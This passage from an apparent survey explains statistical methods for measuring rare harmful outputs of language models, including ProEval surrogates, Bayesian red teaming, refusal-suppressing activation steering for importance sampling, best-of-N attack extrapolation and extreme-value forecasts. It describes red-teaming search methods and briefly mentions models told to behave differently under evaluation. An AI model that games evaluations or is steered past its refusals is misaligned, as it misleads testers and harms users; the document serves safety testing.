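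The formula also assumes that a single ability explains all of a model's results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the differences between models across the eight benchmarks, while three factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm) explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal. A tester who used one ability for both benchmarks would confuse a model that is good at recognizing harmful requests with one that refuses nearly everything. Estimating the abilities separately avoids this confusion.

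With few past models, a prompt's discrimination (how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones) can also look high by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench prompts with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination. A statistical penalty on extreme values raised that share to 68%.

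Prompts that every past model handled well are a greater concern for safety testing. They can't be used to distinguish between those models, so the researchers removed them before fitting the formula, along with prompts that had no answers. That is reasonable for comparing existing models, but a short test built from past results leaves these prompts out, so it can't show when a new model fails on one of them.

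The fitted formula offers a partial check on whether a new model resembles the old ones. If a model fails easy prompts but passes hard ones, its results are improbable at any single ability level, even when its overall score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this check on models they had instructed to be extremely cautious under evaluation. They set it to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. It caught 90% of runs in which the model was cautious only about its weakest category of harm, but 35% of those in which it was cautious about everything. General caution looks much like high ability, so a tester needs the model's earlier results to detect it.

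### A surrogate that relates every pair of prompts

Item response theory reduces a model to one number. A Gaussian process keeps more detail by modeling how results on each pair of prompts correlate. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in April, uses a Gaussian process as a surrogate.

The process starts with a prior, which is what the tester expects before testing the new model. The prior has a predicted score μ for each prompt and a covariance k for each pair of prompts. A positive covariance means models tend to fail both prompts or pass both. If past models have answered the same prompts, μ is their average score on each prompt and k is the covariance of their scores on each pair of prompts.

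If no past model has answered the prompts, the tester can use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and assign a high covariance to prompts with similar embeddings. Huang and colleagues tried both unmodified embeddings and embeddings they had tuned on results from other benchmarks.

When the target's response to prompt x gets the score y, the prediction for every prompt j changes to

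μ_j + [k_jx/(k_xx + σ²)] × (y − μ_x),

where σ² allows for noise in the scores. The prediction moves further when the result is more surprising and when the two prompts are more closely related. The covariances shrink too, with k_ij falling by k_ix·k_jx/(k_xx + σ²). After several tests, the updated predictions and covariances make up the posterior.

To estimate the harm rate on a benchmark of M prompts, the tester averages the predictions for all of them, tested or not. This is Bayesian quadrature. The variance of the estimate is the sum of all the remaining covariances divided by M². Testing prompt x reduces this variance by

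(the average of k_jx over all prompts j)²/(k_xx + σ²),

so ProEval always tests the prompt with the largest reduction. This favours prompts that are closely related to many others.

### A three-prompt example

Suppose five past models have answered three prompts, and 1 marks a harmful response:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
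| Model 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Before any test, the estimated harm rate for a new model is the average of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, or 40%. The variances are 0.30 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.20 for C. A and B have a covariance of 0.20, because models that fail one usually fail the other. C has a covariance of −0.10 with A and −0.15 with B. With σ² set to 0.10, testing A would reduce the variance of the estimate by 0.044, testing B by 0.034 and testing C by 0.001, so ProEval tests A.

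| | A | B | C | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 40% |
| If the response to A is harmful | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 60% |
| If the response to A is harmless | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 27% |

One response changes all three predictions. Without the past results, a single test would have given an estimate of either 100% or 0%.

The standard error falls from 28 percentage points to 18 whichever way the test turns out, because the formula for the variance doesn't include the test result, y. The tester can therefore choose all the prompts in advance and run them in parallel. But for the same reason, the error bar doesn't widen when the new model behaves unlike any of the old ones.

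### How much of the gain comes from the prior

Huang and colleagues tested ProEval on 16 models and nine datasets of 700 to 2,000 prompts each. They left out two of the datasets for models that couldn't read images. ProEval could test a model on only 1% of each dataset, or 7 to 20 prompts. The table gives the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash in percentage points. The last two columns use the same prior, built from past scores, so the difference between them shows how much the choice of prompts adds.

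| Dataset | Random sampling, no prior | Prior, random prompts | Prior, chosen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 10.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| DIVE | 10.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GQA | 5.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Jigsaw | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| StrategyQA | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| SVAMP | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| ToxicChat | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The prior alone accounts for almost four fifths of the average improvement and choosing the prompts accounts for the rest, but the split varies by model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the prior with random prompts had an average error of 6.3 points, slightly worse than the 6.0 points for random sampling without a prior. Choosing the prompts lowered the error to 4.5 points. The method for choosing prompts has no randomness, so its figures come from one run per dataset, and some of the very small errors may be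 luck.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing prompts helped only when the covariances came from past scores. With tuned embeddings, the average error was 5.6 points for random prompts and 7.3 for chosen ones. With unmodified embeddings, it was 9.2 and 10.6, both worse than random sampling. But how well embeddings work evidently depends a great deal on the model. For GPT-4o, choosing prompts with unmodified embeddings cut the average error from 7.1 points to 3.3, slightly below the 3.6 points with past scores.

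Huang and colleagues' main claim is that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than other methods to get within one percentage point of the true score. This figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash on four of the nine datasets. Knowing when the error has reached one point requires the full results, which a tester doesn't have. At the 1% budget, the error was above one point on three of those four datasets.

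The comparison also included active testing with LURE, the weighted estimate from the previous section, using surrogates trained on other models' results. At these tiny budgets, it had average errors of about eight points, worse than random sampling. With 20 labels or fewer, a few large weights can dominate the estimate. ProEval avoids this by averaging its predictions, as active surrogate estimators do, but both methods can give inaccurate estimates if their predictions are wrong.

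### When past models mislead

Negative transfer happens when past results make an estimate worse than it would be without them. The clearest case in the ProEval experiments is Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, on the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. The estimate based on past scores was off by 29.8 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. The other models' scores evidently predicted this one's poorly, and 13 tests weren't enough to overcome the prior. A safety tester would run the same risk with a model much less safe than its predecessors, and that is the kind of model it's most important to catch.

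Huang and colleagues try to prevent this by grouping models that make similar errors on other benchmarks and building the prior only from the target's group. If the group has fewer than three models, ProEval gives no estimate. When they grouped the models by their results on SVAMP, another set of maths problems, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell outside the main group. In one experiment with priors built from only two past models, a bad pair gave up to 100 times the error of a good one.

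This filter needs the target model's results on other benchmarks, so it doesn't work for a completely new model. It also can't detect a new weakness on this benchmark if the model behaves normally on the others.

ProEval had difficulty with the DICES conversations, on which raters often disagree, even when it used past scores. For Gemini 3 Flash, its error was 18.4 points, compared with 6.0 for random sampling. The disagreement may make it harder to predict one model's errors from another's.

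ProEval is also weak on new benchmarks, where it has only embeddings to use. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, unmodified embeddings still beat random sampling on six of the nine datasets. But an error of 26 points on DICES raised the average over all nine to 7.1, slightly worse than random sampling. In this setting, the method starts by predicting a 50% failure rate for every prompt, which would be far too high for rare harm. If testing gave no information about a fifth of the prompts, those prompts alone would add ten percentage points to the estimated harm rate.

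The theory behind ProEval provides little protection against bias. Huang and colleagues prove that its estimate is unbiased, but their proof, unlike the one for LURE, assumes that the new model's scores come from the same distribution as the past models' scores.

The ProEval paper also proves a limit on the error from learning the prior. According to the paper, the limit becomes informative only if the number of past models grows faster than the number of prompts. It suggests that this can happen during development, when a team tests many saved versions of a model on the same prompts. But at realistic sizes, even having more models than prompts isn't enough. With 1,500 prompts, 15 tests, 95% confidence and a total variance of 0.25, about two million past models would be needed to bring the limit below 100 percentage points. The experiments had at most 15, too few for the formula to apply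 on any dataset except SVAMP. The evidence for ProEval is therefore its measured accuracy, which was often good.

### What the safety datasets measure

Four of the nine datasets concern safety: ToxicChat, Jigsaw, DICES and DIVE. In these tests, the model judges whether a piece of text or an image is unsafe, and the score records whether its verdict differs from the human label. On these datasets, ProEval therefore estimates how often the model misjudges safety, not how often it produces harmful output in response to an attack.

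This is useful because testers need to know how accurate their judges are. But a model can be good at recognizing harmful text and still write it when an attacker finds the right prompt, so the results don't show that past models' behaviour predicts how a new model will behave under attack.

An error of one percentage point is also too large when the harm rate is low. If the true rate is 1%, a tester who ran no tests and reported 0% would be within one point. To be useful here, the method would have to be accurate to perhaps a tenth of a point.

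Rare harm creates a more basic problem for a prior built from past scores. If none of the past models failed on a prompt, its average score, variance and covariances are all zero. The update formula then keeps the prediction at zero, even if the new model responds harmfully to that prompt. ProEval also wouldn't favor the prompt for testing, because testing it wouldn't reduce the calculated variance.

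Prompts that no past model failed on could make up most of a safety benchmark. If 15 past models each had an independent 1% chance of failing on any prompt, about 86% of the prompts would have no recorded failures. A tester could give every prompt a small minimum variance, so that a failure at least changes the prediction for that prompt, but would have to choose its size. Testing a random sample of the prompts with no recorded failures would be safer, because it gives an estimate that doesn't depend on the prior.

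Open-ended attacks remove much of the remaining advantage of surrogates built from past scores. An adaptive attacker writes different prompts for each model, so the tester has no past scores on the same prompts and has to use embeddings instead. These surrogates are better suited to fixed prompt sets, especially those a developer reruns on every new version.

### Searching for failures with a surrogate

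The same Gaussian process can search for failures. Huang and colleagues define the target of the search as a superlevel set, meaning all the prompts whose scores reach a threshold λ. If s is the standard deviation of a prediction, the program keeps the prompts for which

μ + βs ≥ λ

and tests the one with the largest variance. When β is zero, it keeps only prompts that have at least an even chance of reaching the threshold. In the three-prompt example, after a harmful response to A, a search with β at zero and a threshold of 0.5 would test B next and ignore C. The preference for high variance stops the program from repeatedly testing prompts whose results it can already predict.

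A pool may not contain every kind of failure, so ProEval can also generate new prompts. It gives a language model several prompts that the target will probably fail and asks for a harder one with the same features. The new prompts tend to resemble the examples, so a search that starts with problems about counting apples may produce more of them. The topic-based version therefore picks a topic separately and asks the language model to apply the pattern of failure to it. It favours topics that have produced failures, but also tries ones it has rarely used.

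The experiments used 100 prompts per run and averaged the results over ten runs. The target was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that the target failed when the surrogate used unmodified embeddings.

| Method | Yes-or-no reasoning | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts from the pool | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Superlevel-set search of the pool | 48.0% | 30.0% |
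| New prompts without guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New prompts modelled on likely failures | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| New prompts modelled on likely failures, with assigned topics | 26.0% | 31.3% |

Searching the pool found about three times as many reasoning failures and about four times as many maths failures as random choice did. Assigning topics produced more varied failures than searching the pool, but it found fewer failures on the reasoning questions than unguided generation did.

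Some failures on generated prompts may be due to flawed questions. In one published maths example, four identical squares cover part of a rug, and the model has to work out the remaining area without being told the size of the squares. The researchers checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro's own answers were correct for 90% of them. Safety tests would face a similar problem with prompts that the generator treats as harmful but a rater would consider harmless.

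Bayesian red teaming, the forerunner of this approach, searched for harmful output, which none of the searches above did. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) start with a pool of user inputs and a limit on the number of queries to the target. Their algorithm first tests a random selection and fits a Gaussian process, the surrogate, to the classifier's scores. It then tests inputs in batches, chosen for their expected improvement, a standard measure that favours inputs likely to score higher than earlier ones. It updates the surrogate after each batch and continues until it reaches the query limit.

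To avoid finding the same failure repeatedly, Lee and colleagues measure how much wording the successful inputs share. The algorithm gives diversity more weight when they share too much and less when they share very little. With the same number of queries, the method found significantly more varied failures than the methods they compared it with. Unlike attackers trained by reinforcement learning, it doesn't have to train a language model to write prompts. It learns from the target's own responses during the search, so it doesn't need other models' results. This makes it better suited to a model with unusual weaknesses, although it must use some of its queries to find them.

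The share of failures in any of these searches isn't a harm rate. In the maths experiment, the target failed 7% of random prompts from the pool but 30% of those the surrogate chose. Weighting can't correct the 30%, because the surrogate doesn't choose prompts at random. With generated prompts, nobody knows how likely a user would be to write them either.

A tester could average the surrogate's predictions over the whole pool after the search, but the estimate would be only as accurate as the surrogate. A safer method would be to sort the pool into groups using the predictions and then draw a random sample from each, as with Neyman allocation. These samples can include prompts from the search only if the random draw happens to select them.

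## Estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs

Finding a failure doesn't show how often it will occur. If a model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times, 1,000 random tests will find no harm about 90% of the time. Testers can estimate such low rates better by artificially making harmful responses more common and correcting the estimate for that change, or by measuring how often less rare harms occur and extrapolating to rarer ones.

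The right method depends on whether the harm comes from rare prompts or from rare responses to the same prompt. An attacker has to find a rare prompt, but can get a rare response by resubmitting the same prompt enough times.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The simplest way to look for rare responses is to sample many responses to the same prompt. The earlier comparison of 1 and 10,000 responses per StrongREJECT request covered only Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the results for all five small open models that Angell and colleagues tested, using 313 requests without any jailbreak.

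| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of responses sampled per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with small samples, but to more with 1,000 responses per request.

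With this many responses, a judge that wrongly flags just one harmless response in 10,000 will make a perfectly safe model seem to fail on 63% of requests. The Olmo result suggests that the judge was much more accurate than this. If its false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about two in 100,000 of Olmo's responses. The rate may be higher for the other models, whose responses may be harder to judge.

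Repetition is also expensive. The experiment used 3.13 million responses per model, and generating and judging that many would cost about $29,000 at the prices given earlier for GPT-6.2 Sol and Luna.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling can estimate the same probabilities from fewer responses. Angell and colleagues draw responses from a proposal model, an altered copy of the target that responds harmfully much more often. They weight each response according to how likely the unaltered target is to generate it.

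For a given prompt, let T(x) be the probability that the target writes response x, and S(x) the probability that the proposal model writes it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge considers the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of a harmful response from the target is

q = the sum of T(x)·h(x) over all possible responses x.

Multiplying and dividing each term by S(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

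q = the sum of S(x) × [T(x)/S(x)] × h(x).

This is the average of [T(x)/S(x)]·h(x) over responses from the proposal model. A tester can therefore draw k responses from that model and estimate q as

(1/k) × the sum of [T(x)/S(x)]·h(x) over the k responses.

The estimate is right on average if the proposal model has some chance of writing every harmful response that the target could write.

Suppose the target responds harmfully to a prompt once in 10,000 times. A sample of 500 ordinary responses has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. If the proposal model responds harmfully 20% of the time, 500 of its responses will include about 100 harmful ones. If these all have the same weight, each weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, the true rate. Its standard error would be about 9% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million responses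 to be as precise.

In practice the weights are far from equal, so the saving is much smaller. The ideal proposal model would generate only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target model. Every weight would then equal q, so one response would be enough to compute q exactly. But nobody can build this model without already knowing which possible responses are harmful.

### Keeping the weights under control

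Angell and colleagues create the proposal model with activation steering, which changes a model's internal state as it generates text. For the harmful requests, they partly suppress a pattern associated with refusal. Stronger suppression produces harmful responses more often, but also makes the proposal model less like the target.

The weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so small differences between the models compound. If the target is 10% less likely than the proposal model to choose each of 200 tokens, the weight is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the few responses with much larger weights.

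To reduce this problem, the researchers switch to the unaltered target partway through each response. The ratio is 1 for every token after the switch, so only the opening tokens affect the weight. With ten tokens from the altered model instead of 200, the weight in the example would be 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

They also mix the two models by averaging their probabilities for each token. With an equal mix, the target can be at most twice as likely as the mixture to choose any token. If the switch comes after ten tokens, the weight therefore can't exceed 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Without the switch, the limit for a 200-token response would be 2²⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful.

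The strength of the steering, the degree of mixing and the switching point all have to suit the target. To choose them, the researchers generate responses with random settings and have the judge mark the harmful ones. They then pick the settings that make the proposal model most likely to write those harmful responses, giving more weight to those the target is likely to write. They applied this procedure, called the cross-entropy method, to 10% of the StrongREJECT requests and used the resulting proposal model for all of them. For every target, it gave more accurate estimates than proposal models with the other steering strengths they tried.

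### How accurate the estimates are

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, they could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 with 500 responses.

The comparison is weakest at these low probabilities. If the true probability is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of 10,000 ordinary responses will be harmful. The researchers left requests with no harmful responses out of their accuracy plots. Among the remaining requests with this true probability, the ordinary estimate would be 58% too high on average. At best, then, this experiment can show agreement to within about a factor of two. It also can't confirm the lowest estimates, such as five in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request.

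A separate check supports the high estimates. The researchers reworded requests and used importance sampling to find the most dangerous wording of each. For 100 requests, they then sampled 100 responses to each wording in the ordinary way. Switching from the original wording to the most dangerous one raised the share of requests with at least one harmful response from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

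A proposal model that misses a kind of harm causes the same problem as a bad surrogate in active testing. Suppose the target gives two kinds of harmful response to a prompt, each with probability 1 in 10,000. The proposal model gives the first kind 20% of the time but the second only once in 100,000 times. More than 99% of 500-response tests will miss the second kind, and their estimates of the total harm rate will be about half the true value on average. In the few tests that include the second kind, a single such response will have a weight of 10 and add two percentage points to the estimate, which is 100 times the true total.

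Importance sampling makes human checks much more practical. In the earlier example, raters could label all 500 responses for $500 and would see about 100 harmful ones, while ordinary sampling would take a million responses to find that many. Angell and colleagues used only one automated judge for the harmful requests, so their estimates include any errors it makes.

The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, two faults that can appear in answers to innocent questions. With 20 leading questions for each fault, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

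All these tests used single questions and small open models that don't reason before answering. With long reasoning or extra turns, each weight would be a product of more ratios, which could make the weights even more uneven. The method also requires access to the target's internals.

### Looking for rare prompts

If harm comes from rare prompts, the tester has to change how they draw prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on tiny models with one, two or four layers. The models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the prompts, which were strings of random tokens of a particular type, such as English words or Python code. They estimated how often a model would follow such a string with a given token.

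The researchers chose tokens whose true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured on 4.3 billion prompts. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. In that many runs, random sampling would usually not produce the chosen token even once.

The importance sampling methods oversampled prompts likely to produce the token, then reweighted the results to reflect the prompts' original probabilities. A method that adjusted each position in the prompt independently did better on the smaller models, while one that allowed for interactions between positions did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

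The researchers also tried activation extrapolation, which records a model's activations on random prompts and estimates how often they would reach values that produce the token. Both methods beat random sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation. But the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A safety tester wouldn't have those probabilities, so estimates in practice would probably be less accurate.

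Importance sampling also fails when the search can't find any prompt that causes the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code for which nobody can feasibly find a matching input. The probability of a particular code is still easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers. Harm that depends on a secret phrase would be just as hard to find by search.

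In principle, a tester can turn any red-teaming method into importance sampling by calculating how likely the method was to produce each prompt and how likely the prompt was under D. Nobody can calculate how likely a human red teamer was to write a particular prompt. The prompt's probability under D is usually unknown too when D is real user traffic, but a tester could replace the traffic with a language model that imitates users and assigns a probability to every prompt.

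### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Testers without access to the target's internals can still extrapolate from ordinary test results. To predict ASR@N, they need to know how vulnerability varies between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this variation with a beta distribution, which belongs to a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. If its parameters are α and β, the average success rate of one attempt across requests is α/(α + β).

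If a request has a success probability θ, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives

ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + N)]/[Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, this is approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C/N^α, with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

The table applies the exact formula to three sets of requests, each with an average single-attempt success rate of 1%.

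| Attempts | All requests equal | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 37% |

In the last column, a few requests are quite vulnerable and most almost never succeed. Repeated attempts soon break the vulnerable ones, and ASR@N then rises slowly. The share of unbroken requests falls faster when α is larger, although Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, which contradicts their formula.

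The researchers estimate α and β from the number of successes on each request in n attempts. Their preferred formula, which they call the anchored estimator, also uses the measured ASR@n:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

If per-attempt success probabilities follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution and the attack success rate within 100 attempts (ASR@100) is 22%, the predicted rate within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.78 × 0.1^0.1 ≈ 38%, close to the exact 37%. Extrapolating from the measured ASR@n reduces the error caused by a poorly fitted distribution.

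A simpler method, used for comparison, treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate. If a request fails all of its first 100 attempts, this method predicts that it will always fail. Under a Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior, the request still has about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 900 attempts.

The experiment covered 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, with 159 HarmBench requests. Predictions of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The prediction takes 15,900 attempts instead of 159,000. At the Sol and Luna prices used earlier, that would cut the cost from about $1,460 to $146, not counting the cost of running the attacker.

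The remaining errors mostly made the targets look too safe. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, the worst by about six points. Reducing the number of requests from 80 to 40 increased the average error modestly, from 2.1 to 2.9 points. For a fixed total number of attempts, making about ten attempts on each of many requests worked better in simulations than making many attempts on a few.

The beta distribution passed the researchers' statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. It did worst when unusually many requests almost always failed or almost always succeeded. It also implies that every request succeeds eventually, which may be false if a filter blocks some of them completely. The researchers suggest including a share π of requests that never succeed, which changes the formula to (1 − π)(1 − C/N^α).

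Estimating π is difficult because a request with a success probability of one in 100,000 will usually produce no successes in 100 attempts, just like an unbreakable one, but would almost certainly produce at least one in a million attempts. The experiment also did not test extrapolation for a robust target, since every combination had an ASR@1000 above 72%. A robust target would produce few of the successes that the method needs for fitting.

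The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it fits an attacker who sends many variants at once but not one who learns from each reply.

### From a test set to a larger deployment

A developer may also want to predict how likely the most dangerous prompt is to produce a harmful response when users will send far more prompts than were tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. It measures the probability q of a harmful response to each test prompt, then studies how the highest values of q grow with the number of prompts.

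Let Q(n) be the value of q that only one prompt in n exceeds. The researchers assume that for large n,

−ln(−ln Q(n)) rises in a straight line with ln n.

The method fits a line to the ten most dangerous test prompts and extends it to larger n. This assumes that the extreme values follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes that extreme value theory allows.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the one-in-100 prompt has a harm probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 prompt has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same proportion with each further factor of ten. The one-in-10,000 prompt would then have a harm probability of 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the one-in-100,000 prompt 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. If the one-in-1,000 prompt had a harm probability of 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 prompt would be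 0.03%. A fit to ten prompts is more stable than this two-point example, but the forecast still depends heavily on a handful of prompts.

The main experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers compared their method with a log-normal fit to all the test prompts. The table converts each method's average error on a logarithmic scale into a factor, so 10× means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

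| Forecast | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest harm probability of any prompt | 50× | 250× |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 6–7× | 2,000–11,000× |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 test prompts | 20× | 300× |

The better method is still often badly wrong. Its forecasts of the highest harm probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the danger less often than the log-normal fit did, in 34% of cases compared with 72%.

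These experiments mostly measured the probability of one harmful answer written in advance, because this can be calculated from a model's internal probabilities in a single step. A model can phrase a harmful answer in many ways, so the probability of one phrasing understates q. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per prompt and counted those containing a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of when the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

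Sampling 100 responses isn't enough for a safer model, because prompts with a harm probability of one in 10,000 will nearly all show zero. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a remedy, and Angell and colleagues supply estimates that could fill this gap. For their own forecast, however, they don't fit a curve to the extremes. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

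1 − F(τ)^n.

If 5% of test prompts exceed the threshold, at least one of 50 new prompts will exceed it with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The formula gave reliable forecasts when the researchers used 30% of 7,725 reworded StrongREJECT requests to predict the rest. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both parts. The formula predicts a zero chance of exceeding any threshold that no test prompt reached, so forecasting beyond the worst test prompt still requires an assumption about the extremes, such as the straight line.

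Neither forecast allows for a change in the kinds of prompts people send, which would happen if attackers adapted to the model. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had measured, but always with prompts from the same source.

### Whether importance sampling escapes the 1/p rule

All these methods try to avoid the problem behind Kaur's bound, which is that the number of clean tests needed grows in proportion to 1/p. Kaur accepts that adaptive or model-assisted elicitation could change the calculation, and says the most important open question about the bound is how such elicitation scales.

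The rule need not apply when testers use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response to a single prompt. In the earlier example, 500 responses give a relative standard error of 9% whether the true probability is one in 10,000 or one in 100 million, provided that the proposal model still responds harmfully 20% of the time and those responses have equal weights. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the tester uses not only whether each response is harmful but also how likely the target model was to write it. A harmful response alone is weak evidence about the target, since the researchers altered the proposal model to produce harm.

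The practical evidence for this workaround is limited. Angell and colleagues could check probabilities only down to about one in 10,000. Wu and Hilton checked them down to one in a billion, but only for single tokens in tiny models.

Ruling out harm is harder because the proposal model may never produce some kinds of harmful response. A tester could guard against this by taking one response in ten from the unaltered target model. But only those responses can reveal a kind of harm that the proposal model never produces, so ruling it out above a rate of p with 95% confidence would take about 3/p of them, or 30/p responses in total. The number of responses needed therefore again scales as 1/p, unless the tester can show that the proposal model covers every kind of harm that matters.

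For the harm rate over a whole distribution of prompts, the gain from importance sampling depends on how much the prompts differ in harm rate. Importance sampling, like taking more responses to each prompt, doesn't reduce the uncertainty from which prompts happen to be in the sample.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has a 10% chance of a harmful response and the others have none, for an overall harm rate p of one in 10,000. About a tenth of the variance of a single random test comes from differences between prompts. Even knowing each sampled prompt's harm probability exactly would therefore reduce the number of prompts needed only tenfold. If the risky prompts became rarer, that number would still grow in proportion to 1/p.

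Taking 500 responses per prompt would then require about 50 times as many responses as ordinary sampling to reach the same precision. A tester who wants the overall harm rate should usually take one weighted response from each of many prompts. To go beyond the tenfold limit, the tester must also draw risky prompts more often, with known probabilities, and so needs some way of recognizing them.

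## Whether test results predict behaviour in deployment

An estimate of the harm rate, however precise, applies only to the population of prompts the tester sampled from. Suppose a model gives harmless responses to all 10,000 prompts in a test, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its harm rate at 0.03%. If 1% of real requests are in a language the test leaves out, and the model responds harmfully to a fifth of those, its harm rate in deployment is at least 0.2%, almost seven times the bound. Harmless responses to another 100,000 prompts from the same source would lower the bound, but the harm rate in deployment would stay the same.

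As Kaur points out, a clean result on test prompts puts no upper limit on harm in deployment unless the tester makes an assumption linking the two. One such assumption is that no prompt is more than K times as likely in real use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most K times the rate in the test, so if K is 20, the bound of 0.03% becomes 0.6%. Justifying a value for K is hard, and in the example no value is large enough because the test has no prompts in the missing language.

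### How benchmarks differ from real use

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries, whether similarity was measured by shared words or by embeddings.

Some of this difference is inevitable, since nearly all the benchmark prompts ask for something harmful and most users don't. Kaur also cautions that the user queries represent ordinary traffic, not attacks. A benchmark could be far from ordinary use and still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intended. Checking whether it does would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

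Differences in wording also don't show how much the harm rates differ. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare the rates more directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They report how often GPT-5.4 failed on the challenging prompts in OpenAI's system card and how often in ChatGPT traffic.

| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in real use |
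|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

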